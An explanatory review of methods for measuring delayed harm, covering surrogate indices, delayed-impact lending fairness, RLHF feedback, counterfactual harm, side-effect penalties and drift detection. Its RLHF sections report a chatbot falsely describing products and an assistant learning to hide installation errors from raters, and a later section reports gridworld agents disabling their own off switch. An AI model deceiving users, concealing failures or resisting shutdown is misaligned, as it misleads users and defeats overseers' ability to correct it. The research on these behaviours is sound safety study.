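A surrogate outcome is an early measurement used in place of a later one. Suppose that 30% of warehouse workers with back pain in their first month have a lasting injury within five years, compared with 5% of the others. If a new lifting aid reduces the share with early pain from 20% to 10%, the predicted injury rate falls from 10% to 7.5%. The employer gets this estimate without waiting five years.

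If the employer handed out painkillers instead, with the same effect on pain, the prediction would again be 7.5%, but the injury rate could stay at 10% or even rise. Pain is a valid surrogate only if, once workers' pain is known, knowing who got the intervention does not improve the prediction of injury. The lifting aid might meet this condition, but the painkillers do not.

Several early measures together may capture more of an intervention's effect than one can. A surrogate index combines them into a single prediction:

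index = E[ Y | S, X ]

An analyst uses old data to fit a model that predicts the late outcome, Y, from a set of early measures, S, and a description of the person beforehand, X. The analyst then compares the average prediction for people with and without the intervention. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the method's assumptions. The surrogate condition must hold for S and X together. Among people with the same X, who gets the intervention must be as good as random. The relationship between early and late outcomes in the old data must also still apply.

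The evidence for the index comes mostly from business, where late outcomes are easy to record. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that, once the first month had passed, an index gave estimates indistinguishable from those based on actual 18-month revenue. A policy that maximised only early revenue did not detectably beat existing practice. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) examined 200 randomised tests at Netflix. Conclusions from 14 days of data agreed with the 63-day results about 95% of the time, but the index detected only 65% to 79% of the changes that had a significant benefit at 63 days. Neither study shows that the method works for harms that take decades to appear.

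An intervention can improve the surrogate but worsen the real outcome, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that an unmeasured factor affecting both early and late outcomes can cause this, even when the early measures capture the intervention's whole effect.

### When equal lending rates do harm

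A fairness rule can act as a surrogate too, if it judges a decision on the day someone makes it. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked what such rules do to borrowers afterwards. In their simulation, a borrower's credit score rises by 75 points after repaying a loan and falls by 150 after a default. If ρ is the chance of repayment, the expected change is:

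75ρ − 150(1 − ρ)

This is zero when ρ is two thirds. A borrower with a 90% chance of repaying gains 52.5 points on average, while one with a 60% chance loses 15.

If the bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, it breaks even when a borrower's chance of repaying, ρ, is 80%. On average, lending to people with a ρ between 67% and 80% loses the bank money but raises their scores. The average effect on a group's scores therefore rises as the bank lends to more of its members, peaks when the next borrower has a two-thirds chance of repaying, and eventually becomes negative.

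Liu and colleagues applied the model to 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. They compared three lending policies: maximising profit alone, lending to black and white applicants at equal rates, and approving equal shares of the black and white applicants who would repay. When a default cost the bank four times what it earned on a repaid loan, the equal-rates rule made the bank lend so widely that the average score of black applicants fell. The other two policies did not lower it. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, none of the three policies caused a decline.

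Liu and colleagues took the repayment rates from real data, but they assumed the size of the score changes and treated a refusal as harmless. Their simulation therefore can't show whether equal-rate lending would have harmed these applicants, though it does show that approval rates alone are not enough to tell. They also found that equal-rate rules are less likely to do harm if the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's ability to repay.

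They suggest choosing loans to raise that group's scores directly, within a limit on lost profit. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) turns this kind of aim into a constraint on training, much like the cost limit in a CMDP. The method needs a measure of how an earlier model's decisions later affected each person, so training can't start until those effects have been measured.

### Satisfaction that rises while the outcome gets worse

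In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a chatbot's replies, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) documents a case in which this feedback became more favourable while the real outcome got worse.

The chatbot advised simulated shoppers. Each shopper had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could choose one of three products or buy nothing. Only the chatbot could see the specifications. Buying an unsuitable product scored −1 and buying nothing scored 0. Buying a suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable option. A larger language model played the shoppers and rated the conversations.

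When ratings came at the end of the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily during training while the average true score fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two of the three televisions had 8K resolution when none did.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) explains how feedback can reward this kind of behaviour. In the paper's model, a rater sees only part of a run, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers the run that seems better on average under that belief. Standard RLHF assumes that the rater saw everything, so it trains the system to produce runs that look good to the rater.

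In one of their examples, an assistant installs software and can keep error messages out of the log. Suppose half of all attempts succeed, and a success is worth 6, a failure shown in the log −5, and a hidden failure −6. Leaving the errors visible is then worth 0.5 on average, and hiding them is worth 0.

The rater can't tell a hidden failure from a skipped installation, which is worth 0, because both leave an empty log. If the rater thinks an empty log means a hidden failure 10% of the time, they value it at −0.6. Hiding errors then appears to be worth 2.7, so the assistant learns to hide them. If the rater puts the chance at 90%, they value the log at −5.4, and hiding errors appears to be worth 0.3, which is less than installing openly.

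Lang and colleagues call this behaviour deceptive inflation. Compared with the best policy, the system makes raters overestimate its results more, and it gets better feedback for doing so. They also define overjustification, in which a system does worse to stop raters underestimating it. For example, an assistant may fill the log with details the user doesn't want, just to prove that an installation worked. Lang and colleagues prove that any worse policy that standard RLHF prefers to the best one must show at least one of these faults, assuming that the same events always produce the same observations.

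Raters cannot see consequences that come after the rating, so they have to guess them. One remedy is to tell the learner what the rater saw and believed. In four small tests, this produced the best policy three times, while standard RLHF never did. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback in that test was consistent with more than one account of what the rater wanted. The remedy also requires knowing what raters believe about things they haven't seen.

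### Judging after simulated consequences

In Liang and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a language model simulates what happens after the shopper acts on the advice, and the rater judges the conversation only after seeing the simulated outcome. Both satisfaction and the true score rose during training with this method.

Two hundred people then tested two finished chatbots, with half using each one. Participants rated their chatbot before and after buyers learned whether their product met the requirement.

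| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |

People also regretted their decisions less often with the second chatbot (23% versus 64%). A company that collected only immediate ratings could not have distinguished the two chatbots.

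The study is good evidence that hindsight changes what a chatbot learns, because tests with real people confirmed the results from simulated shoppers. But the missing information was a fact about the product that was already true during the conversation, so the study didn't test harm that develops later. Liang and colleagues also accept that a simple simulation may not capture long chains of cause and effect.

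### Simulators that miss the harm

Liang and colleagues argue that the method can work even with an inaccurate simulator. The simulator doesn't take the conversation as input, so the chatbot cannot improve the simulated outcome by describing a product falsely. This removes one incentive to deceive, but the chatbot can still learn to recommend products whose faults the simulator leaves out. If the simulator leaves out most of a washing machine's breakdowns, for example, raters will think the machine is more reliable than it is.

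Simulated users also seem to be too easily pleased. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language-model simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks and found that the simulators gave consistently more positive feedback. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) cites earlier findings that tests with simulated users poorly estimate how well an assistant performs with real ones. A simulated user who is too cooperative may also fail to act on bad advice in the ways that lead to harm.

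Developers can quickly find errors in simulated conversations by comparing them with real ones, but they have to wait two years to check a prediction about the next two years.

### Waiting for real outcomes

Real outcomes avoid the simulator's errors, but they arrive slowly. In the example with a mean delay of 12 months, 63% of cases appear within one year and 95% within three. A developer who waited for 95% would be learning from the behaviour of a three-year-old system. In the mortgage results, training only on loans with final outcomes even gave larger errors than counting every pending loan as safe.

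*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that a single judgement can mislead when consequences are delayed, and calls for methods that track how users' evaluations change. *Position* (2026), an opinion paper on language models and well-being, notes that developers rarely measure longer-term outcomes and struggle to turn them into frequent training signals.

A moderate wait may be the best compromise between accurate labels and enough examples. Gaikwad models a project with a fixed end date T and a waiting time W for each label. As W grows, the chance of a wrong label falls exponentially, but the number of usable examples also falls, in proportion to 1 − W/T. In simulation, the classifier's excess error dropped from 6.8 percentage points with no wait to almost zero at a middle value of W, then rose again as examples ran short. On records of about 16 million advertising clicks, longer waits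 only helped. That dataset already held every label, so waiting didn't reduce the number of examples, and the result doesn't test which waiting time is best in a live project.

An operator can also learn some outcomes early, for example by inspecting a machine or calling a customer. Gaikwad's method selects cases where plausible models disagree and the label would probably arrive too late. In simulation, it beat random selection at every budget. Checking early works only if there is already something to find, such as a crack in a blade that will break years later. An examination can't find a cancer that has not yet started.

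## Measuring harm against what would otherwise have happened

The final outcome alone doesn't show whether an action did harm. If a patient dies after treatment, the treatment may have killed someone who would have recovered, or it may have failed to save someone who was dying anyway, and a failure label doesn't distinguish between the two.

Comparing the outcome with a baseline separates the two cases without needing a failure state. The baseline is the action, policy or course of events that would otherwise have applied. An action harms a person if it leaves them worse off than the baseline would have.

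### A formula for harm

Philosophers call this idea the counterfactual comparative account of harm, and Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned it into a formula. Their utility function U measures how good an outcome is for the person affected. Suppose an agent takes action a in circumstances x, and outcome y follows. The harm compared with a default action ā is:

h = E[ max{ 0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y) } ]

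Here y* is the outcome that the default action would have produced for the same person. Nobody observes y*, so the formula averages over its possible values, given what did happen. The max leaves out cases where the default would have been worse. Those cases count as benefit, which has the same formula with the two utilities swapped. An action's expected benefit minus its expected harm equals its average utility minus the default's average utility.

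Estimating y* requires a causal model, which is a set of equations that determine the outcome from the action, the circumstances and hidden factors such as a patient's genes. The analyst infers the likely hidden factors from what happened, holds them fixed, changes the action and recalculates the outcome.

In the paper's main example, half of the patients with a disease die if they get no treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction that nobody can foresee. The default is no treatment. Of 100 patients, the survivors are:

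| Action | Among the 50 who would live untreated | Among the 50 who would die untreated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Treatment 1 | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Treatment 2 | 40 | 40 | 80 |

If survival is worth 1 and death 0, treatment 1 has an expected benefit of 0.3 and no harm. Treatment 2 has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1, because it kills ten in every hundred people who would have lived without it. Both have a net benefit of 0.3, so an algorithm that maximises survival ranks them equally. Richens and colleagues subtract λ times the harm from the utility, which ranks treatment 1 higher for any λ above zero.

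They also applied the penalty to a model of how patients respond to different doses of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. The dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 mg a day, and a λ of 100 lowered the best dose to 17.3 mg. Near the top of the range, a dose with 2% less average effect had 90% less expected harm. These figures come from a model fitted to trial data, and no trial can observe the same patient on two doses at once.

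Penalising harm differs from penalising risk. In another of the paper's examples, an assistant manages an investment whose return has a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. It can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it for $80, or make a trade that adds $10 for certain. An assistant that penalises variance either enlarges the investment or cancels it. It never makes the trade, however strong the penalty, because the trade leaves the variance unchanged. A harm-averse assistant makes the trade once λ exceeds about 12, since the trade cannot leave the investor worse off. With a smaller λ, it multiplies the investment by 20.

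Richens and colleagues call an objective factual if it depends only on the circumstances, the action and what followed. Ordinary rewards and the costs in a CMDP are factual. Richens and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, any factual objective can lead to needless harm after some change in how outcomes arise, meaning that another action would have been less harmful and at least as good on average. Retraining after the change does not solve the problem. The theorem shows that such a change exists, but not that it is likely.

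### Why averages do not show who was harmed

The proof relies on pairs of environments where every action has the same outcome statistics in both but a different amount of harm in each. No amount of outcome data can distinguish the two environments, so such pairs are just as much of a problem for estimating harm.

Suppose a trial finds that 60% of people do well with a treatment and 50% do well without it. All three of these populations of 100 people fit the result:

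| Type of person | Fewest harmed | Outcomes independent | Most harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does well either way | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Does well only with treatment | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| Does well only without treatment (harmed) | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Does badly either way | 40 | 20 | 0 |

The treatment may therefore harm nobody, or it may harm 40% of the people who take it. In general, if Y₁ = 1 means doing well with treatment and Y₀ = 1 means doing well without it, the limits are:

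max{ 0, P(Y₀ = 1) − P(Y₁ = 1) } ≤ share harmed ≤ min{ P(Y₀ = 1), P(Y₁ = 0) }

A larger trial would give more precise values for the 60% and the 50%, but it would not narrow the range between 0 and 40%.

Knowing more about each person can narrow the range for the share of people harmed. Suppose half of the people carry a genetic marker. With treatment, everyone with the marker does well, but only 20% of the others do. Without treatment, half of each group does well. The averages are still 60% with treatment and 50% without. But the treatment can't harm anyone with the marker, and it must harm between 30% and 50% of the rest, so it harms between 15% and 25% of people overall.

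The range is also narrow when the bad outcome is rare under the baseline, as with the cancer linked to DES. The rate among exposed daughters was 1 in 1,000, 40 times the usual risk. If exposed and unexposed daughters were otherwise alike, the drug caused between 97.5 and 100 cases per 100,000 exposed daughters. Averages therefore identify this harm almost exactly, although they took decades to collect.

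For common outcomes, the measured harm depends on the causal model. The 10% harm from treatment 2 assumes that the allergy is equally common among patients who would have lived untreated and those who would have died. The harm would be zero if only those who would have died had the allergy, and 20% if only those who would have lived had it, but survival rates would be the same in all three cases.

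When the model is uncertain, Richens and colleagues suggest penalising the upper limit on harm instead of the estimate, which guarantees that the agent never accepts more harm per unit of benefit than its designer intended. This is safe but crude, because in their example the upper limit is 20% for both treatments, so an agent using it would again have no reason to prefer treatment 1.

### Who chooses the baseline

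Even with a perfect causal model, somebody has to choose the default. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of utility, d, instead of a default action. In their definition, an action harms someone if two conditions hold:

- The outcome's utility is below d.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

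They illustrate the difference with a doctor who prescribes a medicine and a patient who has a very rare allergic reaction, far worse than the original illness. If the default action is to follow clinical guidelines, and these recommend the medicine, the doctor took the default action. The formula of Richens and colleagues then compares that action with itself and gives a harm of zero. Beckers and colleagues can set d at the patient's health before the reaction, so their definition counts the reaction as harm.

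Richens and colleagues reply that a default is a point of comparison, not necessarily the recommended action. Anyone asking whether the medicine itself did harm should compare it with no medicine, and the formula then gives a positive answer. This reply works only if the analyst notices that the usual practice may itself be harmful. A learner whose default is current practice will never detect the harm that practice does.

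The definition from Beckers and colleagues accepts any available alternative as a comparison, so it no longer distinguishes the two treatments when d is set at survival and the doctor can choose treatment 1, treatment 2 or nothing. Treatment 1 then harms the 16% of patients who die on it but would have lived on treatment 2. Treatment 2 also harms 16%, those who die on it but would have lived on treatment 1. Comparing each treatment only with no treatment would restore the difference, but that requires choosing a default action after all.

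Both papers discuss harm by omission. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, yet few people would call this harm. Under both definitions it isn't harm, because the default is that Robin gets no clubs. If Batman had bought Robin clubs every year, Beckers and colleagues would change the default, and keeping the clubs would then be harm. For the same reason, they count not tipping a waiter as harm in the United States but not in much of Europe.

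The choice of default determines whether a machine can do harm by doing nothing. A hospital alarm system, for example, can call a nurse or stay silent. If the default is silence, staying silent counts as zero harm, however many patients die. If the default is the hospital's rule for calling a nurse, each call the system should have made but didn't counts against it.

Another difficulty arises when something else would have caused the same harm. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a man who dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball would have killed him. The heart attack did no harm under a simple comparison, because he would have died anyway. Their test for causation allows some facts to be held as they were. If we hold fixed that the cannonball did not kill him, he would have lived without the heart attack, so the test counts the heart attack as a cause of his death.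 Richens and colleagues reach similar results by leaving chosen causal paths out of the comparison. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the analyst too much freedom to pick paths that produce the desired verdict.

Whether an action counts as harm also depends on which alternatives it is compared with. In another of their examples, an autonomous car is about to hit a stationary one and steers into a safety fence, which injures the driver, Bob. Doing nothing would have injured him more, so the manufacturer can argue that the car chose the lesser injury. Bob argues that an alert would have let him swerve to safety, so the comparison should include that option. Beckers and colleagues don't try to settle the dispute, but under their definition it is about which alternatives to include.

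### Learning a policy that avoids harm to individuals

Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extend the comparison to sequences of decisions. They define two measures for people in state x, where Y(a) is the outcome after action a, and a′ is a reference action:

- **Harm rate:** P( Y(a) < Y(a′) | x ), the share of people who do worse under a.
- **Harm value:** E[ max{ 0, Y(a′) − Y(a) } | x ], the average loss, with people who do no worse counting as zero.

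The harm value is expected harm as Richens and colleagues define it, with the outcome as the utility. The harm rate counts a slight loss the same as a fatal one.

In the paper's opening example, four patients each need two treatments, and each treatment can be surgery or medication. Choosing surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but half of the operations leave the patient worse off than medication would have. Choosing medication for the second treatment lowers the total to 29 and the average harm rate from 1/2 to 1/4.

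Their learning method first estimates the harm rate for each recorded state and action, and subtracts β times that rate from the recorded outcome. It then applies fitted Q-iteration, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, to the adjusted data. Fitted Q-iteration repeatedly estimates each action's long-run value, using its previous estimate to value the next state. Because only the data change, other learning algorithms could use the same adjustment.

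The harm rate is estimable only under strong assumptions. The recorded state must include everything that influenced both the choice of action and its result. The analyst must also assume how a person's outcomes under the two actions are related, because the data never contain both. Li and colleagues assume a bell-shaped distribution with a correlation ρ, which gives:

harm rate = Φ( (r′ − r) / √(σ² + σ′² − 2ρσσ′) )

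Here r and r′ are the average outcomes under a and a′, σ and σ′ are their standard deviations, and Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. Suppose the averages are 6 and 5 and both standard deviations are 2. The harm rate is then 36% if ρ is zero and 13% if ρ is 0.9. Over all possible values of ρ, it ranges from 0 to 40%. No data can identify ρ, so Li and colleagues recommend trying several values.

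They tested the method on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months, with four drug combinations, one of which served as the reference. These are the results with ρ set to zero:

| Policy | Estimated outcome | Estimated harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded treatment | 3.35 | 38.3% |
| Maximise outcome only | 6.06 | 26.8% |
| Harm penalty, β = 3 | 5.32 | 12.2% |
| Harm penalty, β = 5 | 5.11 | 8.1% |
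| Harm penalty, β = 7 | 5.10 | 6.5% |

Li and colleagues report that penalties above 3 reduced harm by about 70% with a comparable outcome. Across the three values of ρ they tried, the reduction at those penalties ranged from 58% to 76%, and the outcome was 13% to 19% lower. The reduction in harm is substantial, but the outcome fell by more than "comparable" suggests.

In the sensitivity test, the policy that maximises outcome alone has a harm rate of 26.8% at every value of ρ, although the formula makes the harm rate depend on ρ. The evaluation may have used one fixed value of ρ. If so, the test shows how ρ affects the policy the method learns, but not how uncertain the measured harm is.

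The harm rate also misses late harm, because it compares outcomes only within the same step. Suppose a drug improves a patient's health this month and damages the liver two years later. Its harm rate this month is zero. The damage lowers later outcomes, so the learner does take it into account, but only as part of an average in which benefits to other patients can outweigh it.

### Penalising only the violations the learner caused

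A robot can also start where some failure is already unavoidable, like the car that is 10 metres from a wall and needs 12 metres to stop. An ordinary constrained learner gets a penalty for hitting the wall whatever it does. Methods that raise the penalty until violations stop will keep raising it forever, which destabilises learning.

Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024), in *Do No Harm*, instead penalise a learner only for doing worse than a default safe policy, such as braking as hard as possible. Let G be the size of the worst constraint violation from now on, with later violations discounted. The harm is:

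H = E[ max{ 0, G(learner) − max{ 0, G(default) } } ]

If maximum braking would leave the car 2 metres short of the room it needs to stop, and the learner's late braking leaves it 5 metres short, the harm is 3, ignoring the discount. If the learner brakes as hard as possible, the harm is zero, although the car still hits the wall. Because of the inner max, a learner with a safe path need not stay as far from the wall as the default would.

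The comparison uses the same random events for both policies. For example, if the learner met a slippery road, the simulator runs the default policy on the same road. This avoids the need to assume a correlation such as ρ, but it requires running the same moment twice, which is possible in a simulator but not in a hospital.

Vaskov and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated rover with uncertain road grip and a tractor that had to park its trailer. They ran each policy from 20,000 random starts, some of which the default policy could not survive. Success in the table is the share of runs that reached the goal safely when the default policy could have stayed safe.

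| Constraint | Rover: success, harm | Tractor: success, harm |
|---|---|---|
| Violate no more often than the default on average | 97%, 4% | 92%, 19% |
| Limit the size of harm | 96%, 5% | 93%, 11% |
| Limit the probability of harm | 99%, 2% | 93%, 17% |

The best version depended on the task. For the tractor, limiting the size of harm worked better than trying to avoid all harm, because avoiding all harm could require braking at exactly the maximum rate, which the learner's random exploration rarely tried. The replays added 5% to training time for the rover and 25% for the tractor.

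The designers' hand-written default policies were not ideal. In the tractor task, the harm-limited learner stayed safe in 9% of runs where the default would have failed, partly because the default never steered to avoid anything. A learner that crashes where only steering could have helped gets no penalty, because the default would have crashed too. The method still needs a measure of violation in every state, so it cannot count damage that no sensor detects.

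### Penalising the loss of options

All of these methods need someone to define a good outcome, at least for the people or objects that might be harmed. A second family avoids this by penalising an agent for removing future options, on the assumption that harmful side effects usually do so. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) subtracts β × d(s; s′) from the task reward, where d measures how far the current state s deviates from a baseline state s′.

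An obvious choice for d is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state. But once a robot has broken one vase it can never get back, so the penalty is already at its maximum and further breakages are free. Relative reachability instead measures how many states the agent has put out of reach:

d(s; s′) = average over all states x of max{ 0, R(s′; x) − R(s; x) }

R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. It is the highest achievable average of γ^N, where N is the number of steps the agent takes to reach x. With γ = 1, it is the highest achievable probability of ever reaching x.

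In a house with two rooms and two vases, a robot can be in either room and each vase can be whole or broken, which makes eight states. At first, all eight are reachable. Breaking one vase leaves four reachable, for a penalty of 0.5, and breaking both leaves two, for a penalty of 0.75. The second vase therefore adds only half as much to the penalty as the first. If there were more vases, each one broken would add half as much as the one before, and the tenth would add about 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, which could correct this but would bring back human judgements about what matters.

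One test of relative reachability used a gridworld, a small simulated world made of squares, in which an agent had to move a box to reach its goal. The shortest route pushed the box permanently into a corner, while a slightly longer route left it where it could be moved back. The agent took the shortest route under the simple penalty for not being able to get back, but took the longer one under relative reachability.

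The baseline state caused different problems. Krakovna and colleagues compared three:

| Baseline state | Behaviour it can produce |
|---|---|
| The state at the start | The agent takes sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a hungry person eating it |
| The state if the agent had done nothing since the start | The agent rescues a vase from a belt, collects its reward, then puts the vase back to break |
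| The state if the agent had done nothing at the last step | Neither of these |

An agent that compares everything with the starting state tries to stop the person from eating, because eating the meal is irreversible. If the agent instead compares the outcome with what would have happened had it done nothing, a rescued vase counts as a change, because the vase would have broken. The agent can then reduce its penalty by letting the vase break afterwards. The third baseline, stepwise inaction, penalizes each change only once, when the agent makes it.

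A single-step comparison would miss delayed effects, such as a vase that the agent puts on a belt and that breaks two steps later. Krakovna and colleagues therefore predict what would follow if the agent did nothing from then on, once from the current state and once from the baseline, and compare the two futures. They replace R(s; x) with:

(1 − γ) × Σₖ γᵏ R(sₖ; x)

sₖ is the state after k steps of doing nothing. This γ is a separate discount, and it shrinks the penalty for slow damage just as a discounted constraint does. The method also depends on correctly predicting what happens when the agent does nothing, and the experiments used a perfect model for this. Krakovna and colleagues chose β using a hidden score of safe performance, which a real-world designer would not have.

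Doing nothing can be dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where inaction at any moment leads to a crash. If the crash is the baseline, the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car. A better baseline would be to keep following the road, but then the designer has to define safe inaction separately for each task.

### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

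Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed in 2019, replaces reachable states with a set of auxiliary goals. As Krakovna and colleagues write it, the penalty is:

d(s; s′) = average over all auxiliary goals g of | V(s′; g) − V(s; g) |

V(s; g) is the most reward the agent could earn from state s if it pursued goal g. Suppose there are two goals, worth 10 and 4 from the baseline state, and an action reduces the second to 1. The penalty is (0 + 3) / 2, or 1.5. The goals need not matter to people, because pushing a box into a corner will interfere with many goals at once. In the box gridworld, this penalty also led the agent to take the safe route.

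The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses, and this affects whether an agent lets people switch it off. Krakovna and colleagues tested agents in a gridworld where they could disable their own off switch, measuring change against a baseline in which the agent did nothing from the start. Agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch, because staying on removed none of their options, while agents penalised for any change did not. But penalising any change also discourages improvements, such as repairing a machine so that it can do more.

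### Learning which actions can be undone

Relative reachability in its exact form compares every pair of states, which is impossible outside small worlds. A learner can get a rougher measure from the order of events in its own recordings, without any labels. It trains a network on pairs of observations from the same run to estimate:

ψ(x, y) = P( x came before y )

If a robot often moves back and forth between two rooms, either room is equally likely to come first, so ψ is about 0.5. A vase is always whole before it is broken, so ψ is close to 1. The learner can then block or penalise any action if ψ for the states before and after it is above a threshold such as 0.9. This is self-supervised learning, because the correct answers come from the recordings.

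The estimate depends on which actions the recorded policy took. If the robot always walked from the kitchen to the hall and never back, the walk would look irreversible. If it never attempted a repair, every fault would look permanent. This method could detect gradual wear if the wear left a trace that only increased. A crack that leaves no trace would seem perfectly reversible, because observations before and after it look the same and ψ stays at 0.5.

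An irreversible action isn't necessarily harmful. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. They rely on the task reward to outweigh the penalty in such cases, which works only if the designer sets the penalty's weight, β, correctly.

### Harm that leaves every option open

Much harm is reversible. Suppose a care robot grips a patient's arm too tightly for an hour, then lets go, and the patient recovers fully. With γ = 1 in the reachability formula, the penalty is zero, because every state is still reachable. With γ = 0.99, the penalty grows with the time needed to return to the baseline state, but it is at most 0.01 if the robot can release the arm in one step. Under the stepwise baseline, this penalty applies once, when the robot tightens its grip. Holding on adds no further penalty, because doing nothing would also leave the grip as it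 was. An hour of pain therefore carries the same penalty as a second of it.

Attainable utility also misses the patient's pain unless one of its auxiliary goals happens to depend on the patient's comfort. Richens and colleagues' formula can count pain over the whole hour, but only if the utility function includes pain and someone can measure it.

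## Detecting gradual change without examples of failure

When nobody can define or measure a harm, a monitor can still compare a system with its own past. Engineers record a machine while they believe it is healthy, and a detector learns what those recordings look like and scores each new reading by how far it differs from them. This method needs no failure labels, cost function or default action. But someone has to judge that the machine was healthy when it was recorded, and the harm has to change something that a sensor measures.

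### Learning what normal looks like

Suppose sensors record a bearing's temperature and vibration every minute, and the two normally rise and fall together. One type of detector measures how far a new reading lies from the healthy ones. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which in squared form is:

(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the new reading, μ is the average healthy reading, and Σ describes how much each measurement varies and how closely the measurements move together. If temperature and vibration have a correlation of 0.9, a reading one standard deviation above average on both scores about 1. A reading one standard deviation above average on temperature and one below on vibration scores 20, although neither value is unusual by itself.

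Density detectors estimate how common similar readings were in the healthy recordings. Kernel density estimation places a small bump over each healthy reading and adds the bumps together. A new reading gets a high anomaly score where the total is low. This suits a machine with two normal speeds, because the method can flag readings between them, where the machine never normally runs, even though the overall average lies there. Kernel density estimation works less well as the number of measurements in each reading grows.

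Detectors based on reconstruction error often use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a reading into a few numbers and then approximately reconstructs the reading from them. The score is the squared difference between the original reading and the reconstruction. A network trained only on healthy data should reconstruct healthy readings well and others badly, though a flexible network sometimes reconstructs abnormal readings well too.

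These detectors usually score one reading or one short stretch at a time, so slow damage may be far advanced before any single reading stands out.

### Adding up small deviations

The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up deviations that are too small to notice individually:

S = max(0, previous S + x − k), with an alarm when S exceeds h

Here x is the latest reading's distance above the normal average, in standard deviations. The test subtracts a small allowance, k, at every step so that ordinary variation doesn't build up. The max stops a long run of low readings from cancelling a later rise. Researchers who study changing data streams call this the Page–Hinkley test. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) explains that the two tests are mathematically equivalent but that users set the normal average differently.

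Suppose wear raises a reading by 0.01 standard deviations per sample, with no noise, and that k = 0.5 and h = 5. S stays at zero for the first 50 samples, until x exceeds 0.5. It then grows by 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on, reaching 0.005 × n(n + 1) after n more samples. S first exceeds 5 when n is 32, so the alarm comes at sample 82, when the reading is only 0.82 standard deviations above normal. A detector that triggers only when the reading reaches three standard deviations above normal would take 300 samples.

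Noise narrows this gap considerably, because a chance spike added to the drift can cross the three-standard-deviation threshold early. If the noise is independent and normally distributed, a detector using that threshold has a 50% chance of raising an alarm by about sample 95. Noise also tends to make CUSUM raise its alarm earlier.

A formula known as Siegmund's approximation, which *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) uses to design such tests, gives the average number of samples before an alarm:

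( e^(−2θH) + 2θH − 1 ) / (2θ²)

Here H is h + 1.166, and θ is the average shift in the readings minus k. With k = 0.5, the formula gives the CUSUM figures below for a sudden, lasting shift.

| Test | Samples between false alarms | Samples to detect a shift of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Single reading above 3 | 741 | 44 |
| CUSUM, h = 5 | 940 | 10 |
| CUSUM, h = 8 | 19,100 | 16 |

Raising the threshold h always reduces false alarms but lengthens the detection delay. The delay grows roughly in proportion to h, while the time between false alarms grows exponentially (Minato, Popineau and colleagues, 2026, *The Blind Spot Paradox*). Raising h from 5 to 8 makes false alarms about 20 times rarer and delays detection by six samples. On the noise-free ramp, the same change moves the alarm from sample 82 to 90.

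*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested CUSUM on simulated scores from a safety classifier. CUSUM detected the change after 931 steps when 4% of the scores came from altered inputs, and after 88 steps when 12% did. A test applied to 100 scores at a time detected the change reliably only when the share reached 20%. The researchers aimed for the same false-alarm rate in each test, but the actual rates differed slightly.

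### When the detector updates its idea of normal

Readings also drift for harmless reasons, such as a change of season or a new group of users. A detector that compares new data with a fixed baseline will eventually treat all of these as faults. Where harmless drift is likely, *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* recommends comparing new data with a rolling window of recent data, although this can also hide slow damage.

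On the same noise-free ramp, a detector that compares each reading with the average of the previous 50 never raises an alarm, however bad the wear gets. The average rises along with the readings, so the gap between them settles near 0.25. This is below k, so S stays at zero.

| What the test treats as normal | Gap between reading and normal | Alarm at sample |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed average from before the wear began | Grows by 0.01 per sample | 82 |
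| The average of all samples since the wear began | Grows by 0.005 per sample | 145 |
| The average of the last 50 samples | Settles near 0.25 | Never |

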